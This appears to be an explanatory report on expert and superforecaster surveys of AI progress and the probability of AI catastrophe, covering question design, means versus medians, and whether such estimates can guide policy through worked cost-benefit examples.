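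Even a perfect reasoner would give different answers to these questions. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%, which is her best answer if the organisers score squared errors, as LEAP does. If they scored absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks more likely.

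By the same reasoning, the published figure is weak evidence of what experts believe. Suppose an expert expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a share *b* if it is not. Her answer *s* then implies that she gives rapid progress a probability of (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). With *s* at 23%, that probability is 23% if she trusts the panel completely (*a* = 100%, *b* = 0%), about 5% if *a* is 85% and *b* is 20%, and about 33% if *a* is 60% and *b* is 5%.

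Respondents also may not have answered the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. LEAP's researchers collected 1.7 million words of written reasoning from panelists and could search the explanations for this question to see how common the mistake was.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text to report that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. The averages given earlier, 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, are also predicted shares of a vote. The institute's researchers defended the question because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote allows the organisers to score the forecasts anyway. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, added that even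 a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can make a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say. He also thought the error had no large effect, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but replied that one question cannot separate a person's view of AI from his view of the panel. An expert who thinks rapid progress has an even chance and trusts the panel to recognise it would answer 50%. So would one who considers rapid progress impossible and thinks the panel votes at random. The question was also one of only a few in the survey about AI progress in general, so readers were especially likely to quote it.

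Bouchard raised a separate objection that the correction does not address. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the closest match, but calling this much progress slow may have raised their idea of what is normal. LEAP could measure this effect by giving a random half of the panel a fourth, slower scenario.

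The scenarios still matter because LEAP now uses them as conditions in other questions. In the spring 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the 2026 figure long before anyone knows how fast AI progressed by 2030, and therefore which forecast applied.

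Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to a blog post in which the institute reported that AI systems were expected to surpass top human forecasters within a few years. The company argued that the post differed greatly from the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells the work of human forecasters, but readers can compare the post with the report themselves.

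For the scenario question, titotal proposed asking panelists directly how likely each level of progress is, and then what share of the panel would agree with them if progress turned out to be rapid. The first answer would show what panelists believe about AI. The second would show how far each panelist trusts the vote, and organisers could score it in 2030.

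## Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

The best-known estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 0.38%, the superforecasters' final median in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), to 18.3%, the mean answer in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two groups answered questions about different events and periods, and one figure is a median while the other is a mean.

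### What each survey asked

AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in two ways. In the older question, which dates from 2016, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and estimate the chance that its long-run effect is extremely bad, for example human extinction. In the newer question, they estimate the chance that future AI progress will end in human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with no deadline and without assuming HLMI. Some respondents instead get a narrower version of the newer question about losing control of AI systems, and others get the general version with "within the next 100 years" added.

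The 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in October 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median was also 5% for the 100-year version and the older question, but 10% for the version about control. Portfolio reports that the general question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% in December 2024. The three versions together received 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. Of those respondents, 51% gave 10% or more, and 26% gave 25% or more.

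In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine learning researchers a question much like AI Impacts' older one (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The experts answered separately for slow AI progress by 2030, where AI is only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress by 2030, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

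| Who answered | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | Long run | 5% |
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | Extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists | Long run | 2% |
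| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, if progress is slow | By 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, if progress is rapid | By 2100 | 10% |

### Why the figures differ

The choice of event can affect the estimate more than anything else. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 62% that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year, their median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

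*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a widely reported study, set its threshold between these two. In a three-round Delphi exercise in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. They judged that if business continues as usual, 18 of these each have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. By comparison, a tenth of humanity is about 830 million people. The financial threshold could be met without any deaths. Americans alone reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion. The study's estimates are therefore compatible with those of LEAP's experts, who gave their far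 larger catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030 even if progress is rapid.

A reader also cannot add the 18 risks together, because they overlap heavily. A single cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, the probability of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

The AI Impacts question covers a broader event than the XPT's because it includes "disempowerment". Grace says in AI Impacts' FAQ that nobody knows how much of the answer concerns literal extinction. She thinks the share may be low, because some respondents wrote in other dangers and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. A respondent who gives 1% to extinction and 4% to humans surviving without any control over their future would answer 5% in the AI Impacts survey and, if they expected either outcome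 to happen before 2100, 1% in the XPT. Calling the 5% a "risk of extinction" would overstate their estimate of extinction fivefold.

A 100-year deadline made little difference to AI researchers' answers in 2023. The median stayed the same, and the share who gave 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%. Most respondents therefore seem to place most of the risk within the next century. Shorter deadlines make a larger difference. LEAP's median estimate, conditional on rapid progress, rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

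According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The claim attracted much attention in September 2026. The median in the 2024 survey was also 10%, but its respondents had no deadline and could count disempowerment as well as extinction. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice the probability that the median LEAP expert, assuming rapid progress, gives a less deadly event by 2050.

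If HLMI is likely to arrive anyway, assuming that it exists should raise the estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome only a little. Suppose a researcher gives such an outcome a 5% chance if HLMI exists, and gives HLMI an 80% chance of arriving, the 2023 survey's pooled figure for arrival by 2110. If the outcome can't happen without HLMI, her unconditional estimate is 0.8 × 5%, or 4%.

The speed of progress makes a larger difference. LEAP's experts consider an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely if progress by 2030 is rapid (10%) as if it is slow (2%). Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Their figures for catastrophes from any cause fit this explanation, because the risk from causes other than AI is about 5 points in both scenarios. If progress is rapid, the median for any cause is 15%, which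 is 5 points above the figure for AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes about 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7%, again about 5 points above the figure for AI. This check is rough, because the medians may come from different people.

But the fivefold difference does not mean that a policy of slowing AI would cut the risk to a fifth. The experts compared worlds with slower and faster progress, and progress in a slower world may have been held back by a technical barrier, which government policy could not create.

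The XPT shows most clearly how much estimates depend on who answers. Its experts and superforecasters answered an identically worded question, yet their medians differed by a factor of eight. For the smaller disaster by 2050, however, LEAP's superforecasters gave a higher probability (70%) than the experts (62%) or the public (35%). The XPT superforecasters' low figure for extinction may therefore reflect a belief that disasters usually stop well short of killing everyone, rather than less concern about AI in general.

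A self-selected audience can give a far higher figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question before an event they attended at Harvard. The organisers had added a remark about AI developing "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from, which explains some of the gap, but people who worry about a subject are also more likely to attend an event about it.

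In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers rose with the models' price, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers the answers unlikely to be independent judgments, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Citing the models' answers as further support for the researchers' estimates would probably count some of the same opinions twice.

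### Mean, median and spread

The mean in 2023 was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%, because answers could be at most five points below the median but up to 95 points above it. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the human answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%. The one in twenty respondents who answered at least 70% therefore contributed at least 3.5 points to the mean, more than the entire lower half, who answered 5% or less and so contributed at most 2.5 points.

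The published shares allow a rough estimate of how much each group of respondents contributed to the 2024 mean of 18.2%. In that round, 49% of respondents gave less than 10%, 25% gave at least 10% but less than 25%, and 26% gave 25% or more. If the first group averaged 2% and the second 13%, together they would contribute about 4 points to the mean. The highest group would have to contribute the other 14 points, which requires an average of about 54%. The mean therefore depends mostly on how much weight that group's answers are given.

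Medians have a different weakness when people answer in round numbers, because a few changed answers can move the median a long way. The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10% between the two rounds, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. In 2023, 47% of respondents to that question gave 10% or more, so a shift of three or four people in every hundred was enough to push that share past half and raise the median to 10%.

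Quartiles would be more useful than either figure. If a survey report gave the range of the middle half of answers as 1% to 25%, readers would know that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at least 25 times higher, at 25% or more. A median of 5% doesn't show that spread, because it could also come from a profession in which everybody said 4%, 5% or 6%. The 1% here is illustrative, but the 2024 shares put the upper quartile at about 25%.

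Journalists sometimes confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience called the 2023 median of 5% the "mean prediction", but the mean was more than three times as high.

People also often confuse the share of experts who hold a view with the probability that experts give. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. The survey was probably the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, held from 1 to 9 October. According to Playtech, that poll also covered self-improving AI systems, and almost 40% of its respondents wanted to slow development. If enough others wanted to stop it, the total would be above half. The survey is unlikely to have been AI Impacts' 2024 survey, published in September, in which only 34% preferred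 slower progress.

Researchers in the Cybernews poll rated how plausible it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 30.4% chose "very plausible". Separately, 9.7% (ten of 103) expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative. Neither figure is a probability of catastrophe, so the 9.7% doesn't mean that AI researchers see a 10% chance of disaster.

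A person can also think extinction is possible without it being their main worry. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will spread false information, and who sees a 5% chance of harm from powerful AI with badly chosen goals, could answer all these questions without contradicting themselves.

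### Whether the figures should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government should require a reason to trust a probability before acting on it. An insurer can justify the chance of a car accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, but there are no similar cases to count for extinction by AI, and people who propose some, such as the fate of less intelligent species, cannot show that they are the right comparison. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, even if no such impact has happened before, but no tested theory connects the abilities of AI systems with human extinction. The remaining reason to trust a probability is trust in the forecasters themselves, but a good record on elections or benchmark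 scores doesn't show that someone can tell a 1% risk of a unique event from a 0.01% risk.

A suitable track record would require many cases. Suppose one forecaster gives every disaster of this kind a 0.4% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. If a disaster does not happen, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 99.6% chance and the second 95%, so the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.05. It would take 64 independent cases in which no disaster happened to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Extinction from AI offers at most one case, and if it happened, nobody would survive to score the forecasts.

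Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof, and the predictions of extinction are not detailed enough for that. Parts of them can be examined, however. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, argues in the same article that a design for a lethal virus would probably fail in practice, because each assembly step must happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Laboratory work could test that claim and change estimates of one route to catastrophe, though it would not produce an overall probability.

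Grace replies that policymakers rely on guesses anyway. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she gives the example of a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully. Either choice depends on a guess about the size of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes the guess down. She agrees that a trustworthy model would be better.

She is right that low estimates have the same defects as high ones, which critics of the surveys can easily miss. An official who ignores the risk because no valid method supports 5% is acting as if the risk were close to zero, and no reference class, theory or record supports that figure either. But that doesn't mean the official should put 5% into a cost-benefit calculation, because a guess can be good enough to justify an investigation and still be too poor to settle how much a country should give up to reduce the risk.

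M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who has conducted many expert elicitations, takes a position between these two in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). He considers elicitation valuable for decisions that must be made before the science is settled, but warns against using it as a cheap substitute for research. Elicitation makes sense only if the experts know enough to support a judgment. He recommends careful preparation and interviews in which experts go through the evidence, because even experts tend to be overconfident. A 15-minute online questionnaire on many subjects falls well short of this.

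Morgan also cautions against averaging the estimates of experts who have different ideas of how the world works. An analyst should instead analyze the decision separately with each expert's estimates and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does not, the analyst can leave the disagreement unresolved.

### Decisions at 0.4%, 5% and 18%

Morgan's advice can be applied to the superforecasters' median in the XPT, the 2023 median and the 2024 mean. Suppose a measure would reduce the probability of catastrophe *p* by a fraction *r*, the catastrophe would cost *L* lives, and the measure itself would cost the equivalent of *C* lives. The measure is worthwhile, counting only expected lives, if

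*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

The break-even probability is therefore *C* / (*rL*). Choosing one forecast over another changes the decision only if the break-even probability lies between them.

In the worst case, an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people. One imaginary measure against this is a $10 billion research programme that would reduce the risk by a hundredth of its size, for example from 5% to 4.95%. If a government would pay $1 million to save a life, the programme's budget is equivalent to 10,000 lives. A second imaginary measure is a ten-year delay to advanced AI that would reduce the risk by a tenth. If AI would otherwise bring medicines that save five million people a year, 50 million people would die because of the delay.

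| Measure | Cost in lives | Lives saved at 0.4% | At 5% | At 18% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 10,000 | 332,000 | 4.2 million | 14.9 million | 0.012% |
| Ten-year delay | 50 million | 3.3 million | 41.5 million | 149 million | 6% |

The research programme is worthwhile at all three probabilities, so its supporters don't need to settle the dispute between superforecasters and AI researchers. The delay is clearly not worthwhile at 0.4%, falls just short at 5% and is clearly worthwhile at 18%, so the choice between a survey's median and its mean could change the decision. One of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration said that a 1% risk and a 25% risk call for the same policy, but that is true only of measures that cost little compared with what they might save.

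The other numbers in the calculation matter just as much, and nobody has measured them either. If the delay would reduce the risk by a fifth, the break-even probability falls to 3%, so the delay is worthwhile at 5%. If the delay achieved nothing because developers in other countries carried on, it would not be worthwhile at any probability. A person who counts the loss of future generations as ten times the loss of everyone alive today would need a risk of only 0.6% to support the delay. The research programme has more room for error. Even at 0.4%, it would break even if it reduced the risk by about one part in 3,000, though research might not achieve even this, or might help developers move faster.

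Some rules set a fixed limit on risk instead of weighing costs. IDM notes that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The researchers' estimate of 18% can't be compared directly with this limit because it doesn't cover a fixed period. If the risk were spread evenly over 75 years, it would be about 1.3% in each five-year period. If it were concentrated in the five years after HLMI arrived, it would far exceed the limit. To apply the limit, a regulator would have to ask the experts for the probability of a catastrophe within five years.

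A single probability of catastrophe for the whole future is even less useful to a company deciding whether to release a particular model. The company needs to know how much the release would add to the risk, and a model could be harmless or dangerous whether the total risk from AI is 0.4% or 18%. Tests of the model's abilities and safeguards are better evidence of the added risk.

Respondents to the 2024 survey agreed much more about AI safety research than about the pace of AI development. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted society to do more or much more safety research. Respondents were divided over which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% in the previous round to 9%.
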